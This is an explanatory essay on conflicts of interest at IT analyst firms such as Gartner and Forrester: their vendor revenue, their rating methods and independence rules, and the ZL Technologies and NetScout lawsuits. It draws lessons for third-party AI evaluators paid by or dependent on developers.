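# Conflicts of interest at IT analyst firms and what they suggest for AI evaluators paid by developers

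## What analyst firms and AI evaluators do, and who pays them

IT analyst firms study technology products and sell research and advice about them, mainly to organisations deciding what to buy. The two best known are Gartner and Forrester, both American. Both publish ratings of the vendors (the companies that sell technology) in a given market and also sell research and advice to many of the same vendors. Critics have long argued that this gives the firms a reason to rate paying vendors too favourably. The firms reply that their internal rules keep sales separate from research.

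A similar arrangement has developed in artificial intelligence. Third-party AI evaluators test AI models, or check safety claims about them, from outside the company that builds the model (the developer). Some take money from the developers whose models they test, while others take none but still need the developer's permission to access the model. Most are young, and there is little record yet of how payment affects their findings. The record on analyst firms is much longer and includes court cases, academic fieldwork and accounts by former insiders. How much of it applies to AI evaluators depends a good deal on who pays whom, and for what.

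### The ratings and how buyers use them

A company that wants to replace its security or payroll software may face dozens of products with overlapping features, and it cannot try them all. Sellers run the demonstrations, and a bad choice can take years to undo because staff have learned the system and it holds the company's data. So the buyer pays an analyst firm that has studied the whole market and talked to other customers. A rating can also protect the manager who made the choice, since a purchase from a top-rated vendor is easier to defend if it goes wrong.

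Gartner's best-known rating is the Magic Quadrant, a square chart of the vendors in one market. The vertical axis is "ability to execute", which is roughly how well a vendor builds, sells and supports its product today. The horizontal axis is "completeness of vision", or how well the vendor understands where the market is going and has a plan to get there. Two lines through the middle make four boxes:

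| | Less complete vision | More complete vision |
|---|---|---|
| **Greater ability to execute** | Challengers | Leaders |
| **Lesser ability to execute** | Niche Players | Visionaries |

Analysts list each vendor's strengths and weaknesses in text that accompanies the chart, but most people remember the dot in the box. Gartner's chief executive, Gene Hall, singled out Magic Quadrants in February 2026 as a product clients value highly. Hall also told investors that Gartner had cut the average time to produce documents of this kind by 75% since 2024, according to the transcript in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026).

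The Forrester Wave is similar but shows more of its scoring. Analysts score each vendor on criteria grouped under its current offering and its strategy, then plot the totals on a chart with bands from Challengers up to Leaders. They also collect feedback from each vendor's customers and put a halo around the markers of vendors whose customers rate them especially well. Forrester publishes the method and lets clients filter many of the Waves by their own priorities to make a shortlist. Clients can then ask an analyst to talk them through it.

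Vendors care so much about Waves and Magic Quadrants because buyers use them to make shortlists. A buyer who starts from one of these reports may invite three or four companies to compete, and a vendor that isn't invited never gets to show that buyer its product. Forrester also markets the Wave to vendors as a way to watch competitors, learn what drives purchases and plan products.

### How money reaches an analyst firm

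Analyst firms earn most of their money from subscriptions. A buyer's subscription lets a set number of its executives use the research library and talk to analysts. Vendors also subscribe. Forrester sells Forrester Decisions to enterprise buyers and a separate package, Forrester Market Insights, to vendors.

Advisory services are paid consultations with analysts, sold by the day or as part of a subscription. An analyst who advises a vendor may also rate its product, and both firms have written rules about what may happen around an evaluation. Gartner tells its shareholders that it advises technology providers on which products to invest in, how to bring them to market and how to price them.

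Conferences bring in money from both sides of the market. Attendees buy tickets, and sponsors, many of them vendors, pay to reach them. Firms also earn money from consulting projects. Some of Forrester's consulting is content marketing, material that clients use to promote themselves, which mostly interests companies with something to sell. Forrester stopped selling strategy consulting in February 2026, so its consulting business now consists of content marketing and advisory work.

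Reprints are the last source of revenue. A vendor that wants to post a Magic Quadrant or a Wave on its website, or send it to prospective customers, has to buy the right to do so.

The table sets out the two firms' income for 2025, from Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* and Forrester's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| | Gartner | Forrester |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $6.5 billion | $396.9 million |
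| Research (Gartner's name for it is "Insights") | $5.07 billion (78%) | $295.6 million (74%) |
| Conferences and events | $645 million (10%) | $13.1 million (3%) |
| Consulting | $552 million (8%) | $88.2 million (22%) |
| Client companies at year end | about 13,300 | about 1,800 |

Gartner also had $227 million of other revenue. It is roughly sixteen times Forrester's size, and neither firm is growing fast. Gartner's contract value, the yearly value of its subscription contracts, rose by 1% in 2025. Forrester's revenue fell by 8%, and Forrester (2026) reported that its contract value was still 3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Slow sales make each lost client more damaging, but they are not evidence about the ratings.

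### How much of it comes from vendors

In its *2024 Annual Report*, Gartner said technology vendors made up "a little under one quarter" of its $5.26 billion contract value. Vendors' subscriptions were therefore worth somewhat less than $1.3 billion a year, not counting anything they spent on conferences or consulting.

Technology vendors' share of Gartner's contract value probably rose a little in 2025. Gartner's chief financial officer, Craig Safian, told investors on the February 2026 call that contract value from vendors had grown by a mid-single-digit percentage, against 1% for the company as a whole. If vendors made up 24% at the end of 2024 and their spending then grew by 5%, their share would have reached about 25% a year later. This estimate uses rounded numbers, and much of the change came from cuts by the US federal government, which reduced contract value from other clients.

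Forrester breaks down its revenue by product, not by type of client, so its vendor share is harder to determine, but reprints give a rough minimum. In Forrester's *2024 Annual Report*, the chief executive, George Colony, said reprints made up 15% of contract value at the end of that year. Forrester (2025) put total contract value at $307.6 million, which makes reprints worth about $46 million a year. Nearly all of that presumably comes from vendors, since they have ratings to advertise, and vendors also buy research subscriptions. Colony also described a deliberate shift towards "user companies" such as banks, with vendors as the secondary market. As part of that shift, Forrester decided to stop pursuing vendors with less than $50 million in revenue, which had made up a meaningful portion of its clients.

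No single client accounted for more than 3% of Forrester's revenue in 2025, or about $12 million. The firm could survive an angry vendor leaving, although the loss might matter more to the salesperson who manages that account.

Reprints deserve more attention than their share of income suggests, because the income from them depends on how the firm rates vendors. A vendor in the Leaders box will often pay to show people the chart, while one in the Niche Players box has much less reason to. Forrester's accounts describe an individual reprint licence as covering a "customer-selected research document", and customers will probably select documents that flatter them.

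Every chart has somebody near the top, and the firm can sell reprints to whoever lands there, so reprint sales don't necessarily give it a reason to favour any particular vendor. The temptation is more general, because a chart with six Leaders has more potential customers for reprints than a chart with two, and a vendor with a large marketing budget is a better prospect than a small one with an equally good product. Forrester has since loosened the link between one rating and one payment. According to Spotlight AR's *Forrester Q4 2024 Earnings Recap*, vendors can now hold a flexible contract and switch between reports over time. One disappointing Wave therefore matters less, as long as the vendor has some other report worth promoting. The product seems to be selling, since Forrester's reprint revenue grew in 2025 while its research revenue as a whole fell by 7%.

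### What third-party AI evaluators do

Much AI evaluation consists of running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, used to score models. HELM, a Stanford University project, gives many models the same tests. On Arena, members of the public compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes produce a ranking. Most of this evaluation happens after a model's release, when anyone can pay for access and a second evaluator who doubts a score can often rerun the test.

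Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. Evaluators who do this tend to look for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether it can complete long tasks without supervision, and whether it deceives the people overseeing it. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, was an early evaluator of this type. The developer usually sees the results first and may use them to decide whether and how to release the model. It may then summarise them in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. The evaluator relies on the developer for the model, for enough time to test it and sometimes for information about how it works. This reliance is called access dependence, and it can exist even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator.

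In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe how customers use evaluation scores to choose a model, investors use them to decide where to put capital, and regulators, who cannot observe a model's abilities directly, use them to decide when to intervene. European Union law also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Dave and colleagues call a model's capability a "credence good" for customers, an economist's term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, because the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. People who buy credence goods have to trust somebody, and Dave and colleagues note that an evaluator may have a conflict of interest when it takes payment from the developers it evaluates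 or sells them services.

### Conflict of interest, bias and suspicion of bias

The fact that vendors pay Gartner doesn't by itself show that Gartner's ratings are for sale, though people often argue as if it did. That claim may be true, but it needs separate evidence, as does the further claim that nobody trusts the ratings.

A conflict of interest is a situation that gives a rater a reason to misjudge. It can be established from contracts and accounts, without examining any ratings. Gartner, for example, rates technology vendors and, by its own figures, gets nearly a quarter of its contract value from them. Documents can also show how serious the conflict is, based on the size of the payments, whether the person who decides the rating gains from them, and whether they are contingent, meaning that their amount or renewal depends on what the rater finds.

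A rating is biased if the rater's interest makes it lean in a particular direction. To show bias, an investigator has to compare the rating with the one the rater would have given without the interest, which is hard. Just checking whether paying vendors get better ratings can be badly misleading. Suppose a market has ten large vendors and ten small ones. Eight of the large vendors and two of the small ones are clients of the analyst firm. The analysts ignore who pays and name half of the large vendors Leaders (four of the eight clients and one of the two non-clients) and none of the small ones. Four of the ten clients are then Leaders, but only one of the ten non-clients is, so paying vendors are four times as likely to be Leaders even though payment had no effect on the ratings.

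There may also be honest reasons why clients get better ratings than non-clients. Good advice from analysts may improve a vendor's product, and a vendor may become a client, or buy reprints, because it has just received a good rating. Better evidence would come from having two raters judge the same product, one paid by the seller and one by somebody else, ideally with the roles assigned at random. A back-check, in which someone else repeats the first rater's measurement, can also show whether the errors favour the party that pays. Without such evidence, a gap between clients' and non-clients' ratings is little more than a reason to investigate further.

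Ratings can also be wrong when nobody has a conflict. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. A fixed formula produced the benchmark scores, so money could not sway the evaluator. The scores still drifted away from how well the models served their users, too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. This was partly because the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the customers did. A bad rating alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone paid for it, though a simulation cannot show how often such errors occur in real markets.

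Surveys and interviews can show whether buyers or vendors believe the ratings are pay to play, meaning that money buys a better rating. Their conduct can also show this, for example if buyers start to ignore the ratings. This evidence does not establish whether the belief is correct, because a vendor with a poor rating has a motive to blame money, and a satisfied buyer has usually seen only the published chart.

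A vendor that believes subscriptions improve ratings may buy one to be safe, so the analyst firm profits from that belief even if its analysts never favor subscribers. Buyers who share the belief may keep using the ratings because their colleagues and competitors do, so steady sales are weak evidence that buyers trust the ratings.

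## The rules Gartner and Forrester have written for themselves

Both firms publish rules meant to keep vendors' money from affecting the ratings. At each firm, analysts choose which vendors to rate, colleagues review the work, and vendors can correct facts before publication. The firms differ most in how they handle an analyst who both advises a vendor and rates it. Gartner limits what the analyst may tell the vendor, while Forrester stops the analyst from advising the vendor during the evaluation.

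A firm's published rules are definite promises that critics can hold it to, but they are not evidence of how its analysts behave. Emails from a lawsuit and the accounts of former analysts are better sources for that.

### Who gets rated

Gartner (2025) explained in *Why Vendors Cannot Withdraw From Gartner Magic Quadrants* that vendors can neither join a Magic Quadrant by request nor withdraw from one. Analysts set inclusion criteria for each market and rate the vendors that meet them, including those that are not clients or do not cooperate. Woodyer (2026), in *Magic Quadrant Vendor Participation Report, 1Q26*, counted 124 Magic Quadrants with 1,039 vendors over twelve months.

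Forrester also refuses vendors' requests to leave a Wave, though it reserves the right to remove a vendor itself. If vendors could opt out, those expecting a poor rating would do so. Large vendors could also pressure analysts by threatening to leave, because a chart without the biggest names is less useful to buyers.

Forrester covers more than 2,500 vendors in its Waves and a related series of market reports, and about half of them have a commercial relationship with the firm. Vendors therefore don't have to pay to be covered, but the figure doesn't show whether those that do pay get better scores.

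At Gartner, money could still affect inclusion indirectly. One criterion is customer interest, which analysts judge partly from client inquiries and "vendor engagement", according to Gartner's *FAQ* on the Magic Quadrant. Gartner doesn't define vendor engagement there. Any vendor can give free briefings, but if the term also covers paid consultations, vendors that buy them have an advantage. Client inquiries could also reflect vendors' spending, since a vendor that buys exhibit space at a Gartner conference meets buyers who may later ask analysts about it.

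Vendors that pay nothing can still present their products to analysts, but they have to pay for advice. A vendor briefing usually lasts 45 minutes, with one or two analysts on the call. The vendor does nearly all the talking, and the analysts may ask for clarification but aren't supposed to give feedback. Analysts accept requests based on their interest in the vendor and its market, not on any fee, according to Gartner's *Vendor Briefings*. DiPerna (2019), in *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?*, put the number of briefings in 2018 at more than 12,000.

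Some vendors decline to cooperate, but Forrester can still evaluate them. It treats a vendor as a full participant if the vendor fills out a questionnaire and gives a briefing or demonstration. For other vendors, analysts use public information, interviews with customers and, where necessary, estimates. Under Forrester's participation policy, these vendors also lose the right to comment on their scorecards or take a dispute to a manager, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

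Outsiders can see Gartner applying a similar rule in its public logs, *Corrections 2025* and *Corrections 2026*. In October 2025 it republished its Magic Quadrant for cloud finance software to clarify that Oracle had declined requests for supplemental information and that the analysis drew on other sources. In February 2026 it added a similar disclaimer about the participation of Acceldata, a data-quality vendor. Gartner made both clarifications after publication, so some buyers may have read the charts without them.

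### Who decides the scores

Gartner's analysts use 15 weighted criteria for a Magic Quadrant, seven for ability to execute and eight for completeness of vision. According to the Gartner ombuds' FAQ, other analysts review each piece of research, and a manager must also review it before publication. The firm describes the finished chart as a consensus, not one analyst's opinion. *How Markets and Vendors Are Evaluated in Gartner Magic Quadrants* (Flewelling, Weaver and Black, 2024) explains the method in detail, but only clients can read it.

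At Forrester, an analyst works out the criteria and the scoring framework with a research director, who also reviews all the scores. A project manager keeps the schedule and deals with the vendors. The process takes about 18 weeks, and Forrester publishes its main steps.

| Approximate time | Step |
|---|---|
| Preparation | The analyst defines the market, identifies vendors and drafts the criteria |
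| Kickoff | Forrester invites vendors and sends them the materials |
| Week 4 | Vendors return the questionnaire and name reference customers |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | Vendors brief the analyst and demonstrate their products |
| Weeks 10 and 11 | Vendors receive initial scores and can start to dispute them |
| Five days before publication | Vendors see the final report but can no longer dispute it |
| Week 18 | Forrester publishes the Wave |

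Vendors choose their own reference customers, and presumably choose satisfied ones. Analysts can talk to other customers if they think it necessary. If a vendor asks a reference customer to revise its answers after an interview, the vendor may lose some or all of its right to review the scores.

Having several people check the scores makes it harder for one analyst to favour a client. It is less useful against a bias the whole firm shares, because the reviewers all work there.

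### What a vendor can see and dispute

During the review period, a participating vendor sees its own scores, the text about its product and its place on the Forrester Wave graphic. It can challenge factual errors but not the criteria, their weights or the scoring scales, which Forrester regards as matters of opinion. It also can't challenge how analysts interpreted customers' feedback or scored a competitor.

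A vendor that still disagrees with the analyst can go to the research director. After that it can ask for a call with the group director and a team that oversees Waves across the firm, but Forrester may refuse. Account managers and top executives must stay out of the process and send any vendor that contacts them back to the research team. Forrester's *Integrity Policy* also keeps the company's board members out of evaluations.

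This rule prohibits an obvious way to pressure analysts. Forrester reports that disappointed vendors have threatened to stop doing business with it, and account managers have the most immediate reason to care about such threats. An account manager who privately pressured an analyst would break the rule, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Gartner offers every vendor in a Magic Quadrant a factual review before publication. For its research in general, it says vendors sometimes get to review a document and have between four hours and a week to do so, depending on the document's length.

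Vendors may also have input on a report after publication. On June 1, 2026, Gartner published *ServiceNow AI Control Tower Will Not End Agentic AI Sprawl*, a report about a product from ServiceNow, a large business-software company. Gartner withdrew it the next day "pending additional reviews" and republished it under the same title two weeks later, after what it described in its corrections log as "additional review from the vendor". Gartner didn't describe any changes in the log, so an outsider can't tell whether ServiceNow corrected a mistake, persuaded the analysts to soften a judgement, or changed nothing.

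Other entries in Gartner's log are more informative. In March 2026 the firm put a report on governing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through external review and republished it six days later, noting that no changes were necessary. In November 2025 it changed ten ratings of security products by 0.1 points each to correct rounding errors. Readers can learn a fair amount about Gartner's mistakes from the log, but much less about how the firm settles disagreements with vendors.

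### Where complaints go

Gartner has an Office of the Ombuds, which investigates complaints about the fairness and accuracy of its research. Any vendor in a Magic Quadrant can complain to the office, even if it isn't a Gartner client. Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* says the office is also meant to protect analysts, who can turn to it if somebody tries to influence their work. Gartner says it is the only research organisation of its kind with such an office.

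Gartner's ombuds is independent of the parts of the company that gain most from keeping vendors happy. Kart (2023), who leads the office, writes that it is in the legal and compliance department, outside research, consulting, sales and service. It reports to the general counsel, Gartner's top lawyer. That protects the ombuds from pressure by sales managers, but the general counsel's job also includes defending Gartner when a vendor sues. An ombuds who finds a complaint justified may give the vendor evidence to use against the company.

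How often that happens is unknown. According to Gartner's *Office of the Ombuds*, the office's duties include documenting its responses to comments about objectivity, so Gartner should have the material for annual statistics. Gartner's list of the office's posts has 12 entries from 2010 to 2025. It includes just one case study of how the office handles complaints, from 2019, and no figures on how many complaints the office received or upheld. Even basic numbers would help. For example, if the ombuds upheld complaints from clients far more often than those from non-clients, that would be worth investigating.

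Forrester's published procedures don't mention an equivalent office. A vendor disputing a Wave takes the dispute to the research managers, and anyone with a broader concern can write to the compliance address in Forrester's *Fact-based research. Objective advice*.

### Limits on content and limits on time

*How Gartner Experts Work With Vendors* (Gartner, 2025) lists market trends, business challenges and go-to-market strategy (how to price, promote and sell a product) as suitable subjects for paid advice to vendors. Analysts may not discuss planned or ongoing research or specific scores, tell a vendor how to improve its position in a rating, or comment on its briefing materials.

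Gartner lists a separate document, *Analyst Interactions with Vendors*, on its policy page and describes it as clarifying longstanding guidance. The ombuds' 2025 summary of the rules doesn't mention any period when analysts must stop advising vendors.

Forrester has a quiet period for the analyst conducting a Wave evaluation. From kickoff until publication, that analyst must turn down inquiries and advisory work about the market being evaluated from any vendor in the Wave. The published rule doesn't stop the vendor from consulting other Forrester analysts, or from asking the same analyst about a different market.

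A time limit is easier to check than Gartner's rule. An investigator would need little more than the dates and subjects of the analyst's calls, although people could disagree about whether two related products belong to the same market. To check Gartner's rule, the investigator would need to know what people said on each call and decide whether a remark about strategy was really a hint about the rating.

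Outsiders currently can't do either, because neither firm publishes its call records. A vendor in a Wave knows if the analyst turns down its own request for advice, but it can't see whether the analyst advised a competitor on a call.

Gartner's rule also leaves a lot of room for influence, because the permitted subjects overlap with the rating criteria. In the Magic Quadrant, Gartner scores vendors on their marketing strategy, sales strategy, product strategy and business model, among other things. If an analyst tells a paying client that hospitals want a version of its software designed for them, this is ordinary market advice that doesn't mention the Magic Quadrant. But one of the 15 criteria is the vendor's strategy for particular industries, so a client that follows the advice may well score higher.

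The overlap is greatest on the vision axis. Gartner defines Visionaries as vendors that "align with the Gartner view of how a market will evolve", and clients can pay to ask an analyst about that view.

Influencer Relations, a consultancy that helps vendors deal with analysts, describes paid inquiries as a way to test messages and get feedback on product plans. It also says that vendors who use them build deeper relationships with analysts and leave them better informed about the vendors' business. The consultancy has a reason to promote contact with analysts, but its account is compatible with Gartner's published rule.

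DiPerna, who worked in the ombuds' office, defended the sale of advice by arguing that analysts hear from thousands of buyers and can help vendors meet those buyers' needs. That argument seems right for advice that improves the product but weaker for advice about presentation, since a vendor that learns which arguments impress the analyst can gain an advantage without changing its product.

Forrester's quiet period prevents this kind of coaching during the evaluation, but not in the month before kickoff. A vendor could spend a day then with the analyst who is about to score it. Forrester says it drafts the criteria in the preparation stage, apparently before the quiet period begins, so a client who argues persuasively for the importance of some feature might affect what the Wave measures. Competitors couldn't appeal, because Forrester doesn't accept disputes about criteria.

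The vendor might even have time to act on what it learned, because a Wave covers products that are generally available by the questionnaire deadline, about four weeks after kickoff. If Forrester published a Wave on the same market every year, with an 18-week quiet period, the analyst could advise vendors for the other 34 weeks.

A firm could combine a year-round content limit with a quiet period around each evaluation, but neither would stop vendors from paying the firm. A vendor's subscription continues during a quiet period, and its contract may come up for renewal while the analyst is deciding on the score.

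Quiet periods are also harder to fit into a faster schedule. Rockhold reports in *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence* that Gartner is trying out twice-yearly Magic Quadrants in some markets and expanding a version for newer markets, which it may update as often as every eight weeks. With a quiet period around each update, analysts would have little time left to advise vendors, a problem that a content limit doesn't have.

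But the same changes may put more strain on the content limit. Gartner is asking vendors fewer questions and, in the newer format, giving more weight to analysts' own opinions. Rockhold, who advises vendors on dealing with analysts, therefore expects briefings and relationships to matter more, and tells vendors to treat inquiries as "the brain" of their effort.

### Shares, gifts and pay

Both firms also have rules about analysts' personal interests. Gartner bans its analysts and their managers from owning shares in the companies or sectors they cover. The executives on its operating committee can't own shares in any technology company, and no employee may sit on the board of an IT company within the scope of its research. Gartner's *Code of Conduct* (2022) sets a general limit of $150 a year on gifts from any one person, with lower limits in some countries and business units.

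Forrester's current integrity policy restricts board seats and endorsements and limits what employees can accept for travel, but unlike its older codes, it doesn't cover shareholdings. Forrester's *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics* (2004) barred analysts from trading in the securities of companies that Forrester was actively researching. Forrester's *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics* (2019) instead refers to a separate research policy that "cautions" employees about investments that could undermine their objectivity. The 2019 code also bans employees from investing in companies whose relationship with Forrester they manage, and it mentions a $100 limit on gifts from vendors. The vaguer language on analysts doesn't prove that Forrester dropped the earlier ban, since a detailed internal policy may still contain it.

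Pay could matter more than gifts. An analyst whose bonus depended on keeping vendor clients would have a direct interest in pleasing them, which a ban on golf outings would do little to reduce. Gartner's code describes a "pay-for-performance" system but doesn't define performance for analysts or state whether vendor revenue counts toward it. Forrester's published rules don't explain how it pays analysts either. If vendor revenue has no effect on analysts' pay, either firm could say so publicly without revealing anyone's salary.

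Both firms limit how clients can use the work they commission. Forrester keeps its paid product comparisons confidential. Other paid work meant for the public can't name companies or products, except in Forrester's Total Economic Impact studies, which estimate the financial return from a particular product. Gartner's consulting arm also accepts commissions from vendors, but clients generally can't share the results outside their own organisation, and Gartner doesn't use them in its research.

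### What neither firm publishes

Neither Gartner nor Forrester reveals how much each rated vendor pays it. Gartner gives the total that technology vendors pay, and Forrester gives the rough share of covered vendors that have a commercial relationship with it, but a buyer reading a chart can't tell which of the companies on it are clients. Gartner withholds this deliberately, as its code treats clients' identities as confidential and a salesperson may not name a client unless that client has agreed to act as a reference.

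Companies may have good reasons for not wanting competitors to know what advice they buy. But keeping client lists secret also prevents outsiders from running even simple tests of whether being a client affects a vendor's position. With a list, researchers could compare paying and non-paying vendors of similar size in the same market, or check whether a vendor's position changed after it became a client. The results would be hard to interpret, but they would be better evidence than an unsupported assurance that client status has no effect.

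The public doesn't get the full scoring data either. When Forrester launched an interactive version of the Wave, it explained that paying clients can see the criteria, scales and scores for each one. Someone who sees only the chart on a vendor's website has much less information.

Neither firm publishes an outside audit of whether its staff follow these rules. Gartner does audit some of its work. In October 2025 it corrected two documents on AI consulting after "an audit of our processes" found that staff had failed to include final information from EY, the accounting and consulting firm. Gartner didn't name the auditor in the notice, and the problem was careless handling of data, not a conflict of interest. To audit the conflict rules, an outside auditor would need access to client lists, call records and pay arrangements, but could then check Forrester's quiet period or Gartner's ban on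 shareholdings without judging whether any product deserved its rating.

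## What the lawsuits against Gartner revealed

Two vendors, ZL Technologies and NetScout Systems, sued Gartner over their positions in Magic Quadrants, and both lost. ZL's case ended before any court examined evidence, so it mainly shows how American law treats ratings. NetScout's lasted longer, and its record includes internal emails, draft charts and a description of how Gartner appraised its analysts. Shareholders are now suing Gartner too, but Cohen Milstein's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) concerns statements to investors about demand and competition from AI, not ratings.

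### ZL Technologies and the "niche" label

ZL sells software that large organisations use to store and search old emails. From 2005, Gartner put ZL in the Niche Players box every year, while its much larger competitor Symantec was a Leader, usually the only one. ZL sued Gartner in 2009 for defamation and trade libel (false statements that damage the reputation of a company's products). It said its software searched faster, more accurately and more completely than Symantec's, and that some customers refused to consider any vendor outside the Leaders box.

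ZL also said that a vendor paying $25,000 or more a year for a subscription could talk to the analysts covering its market and tailor its presentation to their views, while a vendor that didn't pay could only give briefings. According to ZL, this gave Gartner a financial interest in favouring the vendors that paid.

Jeremy Fogel, the federal judge in California who heard the case, didn't have to decide whether any of this was true. Gartner had asked him to dismiss the suit, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are correct and asks whether they support a valid claim. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.*, Fogel (2010) ruled that they didn't, because the First Amendment protects pure opinion from such claims. He added in a footnote that a rater's economic bias doesn't remove this protection, so ZL could have been right about Gartner's incentives and still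 lost.

ZL appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In the Ninth Circuit's *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), three judges upheld the dismissal in a short ruling. They used a three-part test to decide whether a statement implies an objective fact:

1. Does the general tenor of the whole work suggest that the writer is not asserting objective facts?
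2. Does the writer use figurative or exaggerated language that gives the same impression?
3. Can anyone prove the statement true or false?

On the first point, Gartner described the contents of its reports as opinions and each vendor's placement as "Gartner's view". ZL had its best argument on the second, since a Magic Quadrant contains no obvious hyperbole, but Fogel had replied that the two axes were plainly subjective. On the third, the appeals judges noted that only one of Gartner's 15 criteria directly concerned the product, and they saw no indication that Gartner had tested it. Gartner had relied on surveys of vendors, more than 1,000 conversations with its own customers and over 70 with customers the vendors suggested. The judges concluded that nobody could prove a placement on the chart true or false.

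Fogel compared the case with an earlier one about the television commentator Andy Rooney, who had told viewers that a windscreen treatment "didn't work". That court treated the remark as a statement of fact, since anyone can put the product on a windscreen and see whether it repels rain. If Gartner had written that ZL's software failed to find stored emails, ZL might have had a similar claim, because that is much easier to test than whether ZL is a "niche player".

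ZL also pointed out that a Gartner vice president had said the Magic Quadrant came from a "rigorous mathematical model". Fogel answered that the model combines subjective judgements using subjective weights. Suppose a vendor scores 4 out of 5 for product strategy and 2 for marketing strategy. If the two count equally, its average is 3.0, but if marketing counts for 70%, the average falls to 2.6. Both calculations are correct, and no test of the product can determine which weights are right.

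In Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit 'misleading'*, ZL argued that Gartner misled businesses that expected better by selling its research as fact-based and then defending it in court as opinion. Fogel replied that most opinions rest partly on facts and are still opinions. That seems legally right, but it means buyers usually can't rely on a vendor's defamation suit to test whether a placement was fair, even if the analyst had a strong reason to get it wrong.

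The US Supreme Court declined to hear ZL's case. The Ninth Circuit's ruling didn't set a binding precedent, but the Connecticut judges who later heard NetScout's appeal drew heavily on Fogel's reasoning.

### Analysts who rated vendors and sold them advice

NetScout sells products for monitoring computer networks and had revenue of about $400 million in 2014. Gartner named it a Challenger in a Magic Quadrant that March. Five months later NetScout (2014) sued for defamation and unfair trade practices, alleging that Gartner ranked vendors higher for buying its services. The complaint, as quoted in Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*, called Gartner's business "extortionate by its very nature".

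Gartner tried to end this case early too, but a Connecticut judge refused in December 2015 because Gartner had not yet shown that its statements were protected opinion, according to NetScout's *Rejects Gartner's Attempt to Dismiss Case* (2015). In September 2017, the trial court granted Gartner summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Connecticut Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020).

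A court may grant summary judgment only if no reasonable jury could find for the side opposing it, even when the evidence is read as favourably as possible to that side. The justices therefore described the facts in the way most favourable to NetScout, and no jury weighed that account against Gartner's.

In that account, the analysts who marketed and delivered paid advice to vendors were also on the team that placed vendors on the chart. Gartner judged analysts' performance partly on the revenue they generated, including from selling this advice. Gartner doesn't disclose in its current rules whether vendor revenue counts towards analysts' pay, so the description in the NetScout case is unusually valuable, even though it is more than a decade old.

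An analyst in this position had a personal interest in selling advice to vendors and could also help or hurt those vendors in a rating. It is harder to tell how strong that interest was, because the Connecticut Supreme Court didn't specify how much of an appraisal depended on revenue or how appraisals affected pay. The court also noted that the exact nature of the consulting services was unclear from the record. If revenue made up 5% of an appraisal, an analyst could probably annoy a vendor without much risk, but the risk would be much greater if it made up 50%.

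The emails show that a Gartner analyst took an interest in sales. In January 2013 Jonah Kowall, the research vice president who later circulated drafts of the disputed chart, wrote to Julie Dempster, the account executive responsible for NetScout. He said he didn't understand why NetScout stayed away from shows and bought no advisory services. In the same email, he mentioned that NetScout appeared in a lot of Gartner's research and might be in a Magic Quadrant that year. In April he complained that NetScout didn't work with Gartner as its competitors did, and said advisory services could help it strategically.

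Dempster was more open about the commercial purpose. In July she told Kowall that a day of advisory services was "so key for us to gain exposure and further licensing and engagements". Three weeks later, Gartner announced that it would publish a new Magic Quadrant covering NetScout's market.

These emails are good evidence of a conflict of interest but weaker evidence of a corrupt bargain, because neither Kowall nor Dempster suggested that NetScout's rating would depend on what it bought. Kowall also had complaints that weren't about money. He thought NetScout had perhaps the worst public and analyst relations, and the poorest marketing, of all the vendors he dealt with, and he wanted to speak to more people there. An analyst could honestly believe that such a company needed advice.

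NetScout's chief executive, Anil Singhal, testified that a Gartner analyst had told him to spend more on marketing. He took this as code for buying more from Gartner. NetScout also pointed to a message in which Gartner said it needed to "fix things" with the company. The justices read both remarks as only suggestions for improvement. Their reading of the marketing advice is plausible, since Gartner scores vendors on marketing and had also told ZL, in a published report, to invest more in it.

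### How NetScout moved from Leader to Challenger

NetScout accepted Gartner's invitation to take part in the evaluation and returned its survey on October 1, 2013. The part of the record that looks worst for Gartner covers four days that December.

| Date | Event | NetScout's place on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2013 | Kowall circulates a draft | Leaders |
| December 3 | NetScout tells Dempster it won't take part in an advisory day | |
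| December 4 | Kowall circulates a second draft | On the line between Leaders and Challengers |
| December 5 | Kowall circulates a third draft | Challengers |
| January 9, 2014 | NetScout receives a draft of the report | Challengers |
| March 6 | Gartner publishes the report | Challengers |

NetScout turned down the advisory day on December 3, and its position was worse the next day. A reader who knew only these dates might conclude that Gartner had punished NetScout.

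That story doesn't fit very well with what Kowall wrote at the time. NetScout sent its refusal to Dempster, and the justices mentioned no message in which she passed it on to Kowall before he revised the chart. He had also known for most of the year that NetScout wasn't buying advice. When he sent out the second draft, he argued that NetScout and one other vendor "should technically be leaders here, or at least on the line", and suggested that both might be placed too low on ability to execute. Someone trying to punish NetScout would have had little reason to write that.

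The next day Kowall reported that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control". In the new draft NetScout was higher on ability to execute but lower on completeness of vision, which put it well inside the Challengers quadrant. Several colleagues who reviewed the draft asked why NetScout wasn't a Leader. Peer review did what Gartner says it is for, at least to that extent, but NetScout's position didn't change.

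The Connecticut Supreme Court gave two main reasons why a jury could not infer pay-to-play from the drafts. Nearly all the vendors' positions got worse as the analysts changed the weightings, and NetScout stayed in roughly the same place relative to the others. Nobody in the emails linked the changes to how much vendors spent. The justices regarded the emails as an open debate among analysts about where each vendor belonged.

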